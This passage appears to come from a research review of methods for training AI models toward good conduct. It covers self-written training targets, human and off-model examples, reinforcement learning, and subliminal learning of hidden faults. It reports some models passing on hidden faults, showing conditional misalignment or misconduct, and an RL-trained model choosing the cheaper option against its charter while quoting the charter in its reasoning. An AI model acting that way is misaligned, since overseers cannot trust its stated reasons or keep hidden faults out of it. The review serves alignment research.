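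A developer can't be sure what a dataset will teach just by reading it. The risk seems greatest when teacher and student are closely related, which is also when the targets are easiest for the student to learn from. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on through examples that look harmless. The same process could conceivably help when Claude writes under a good instruction, but nobody has tested that. The large effect of the final rewrite suggests that the training worked mostly through the visible content.

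The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. This is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Choosing who writes the examples

None of these studies compares human-written examples of good conduct with model-written ones. LIMA's results suggest that a few example refusals can do much to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, at least when the harmful intent is explicit. But human writers leave out situations that a model may reach, such as a harmful answer already half written, and they may rely on knowledge the model lacks. People can still contribute a great deal by writing the constitution and the instructions that a model follows when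 it writes its own examples, as people do at Anthropic.

A different model can supply examples of good conduct that the student can't produce even with help. But off-model SFT sometimes reduces the student's abilities, and it increased conditional misalignment in two of the three models that Dubiński and colleagues tested. Their results with reasoning traces suggest keeping the reasons in the examples. A developer could also ask the student to rewrite the other model's answers, though these studies did not test whether that works for teaching values.

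Training targets written by the student itself, with instructions and revision, have the best direct evidence, from *Teaching Claude Why*. This approach requires a good judge and a student that already behaves much better with guidance than without it. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts using the model that normally scored Claude's answers in training, the results were worse than with a simple check for the unethical action. They think the scoring model shared Claude's poor judgment about how to behave in such situations. As in the studies of weak supervision, a student is unlikely to correct errors that its supervisor also tends to make. Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice instead of Claude Opus 4, because Opus was more prone to misconduct.

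**The student can generate its own training data during reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's strongest evidence for this option is *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). Rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But the method needs a reward that distinguishes good conduct from bad, and it can't reinforce conduct the student never shows. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on assignments where the charter and the price favoured the same crew, their model mostly learned to choose the cheaper crew, even though its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter.

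Developers can combine these options. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution, then on revised answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits added up. They also found that varying the settings of simple chat exercises, by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions, made the model improve faster on the tests of autonomous misconduct, even though it never needed the tools.
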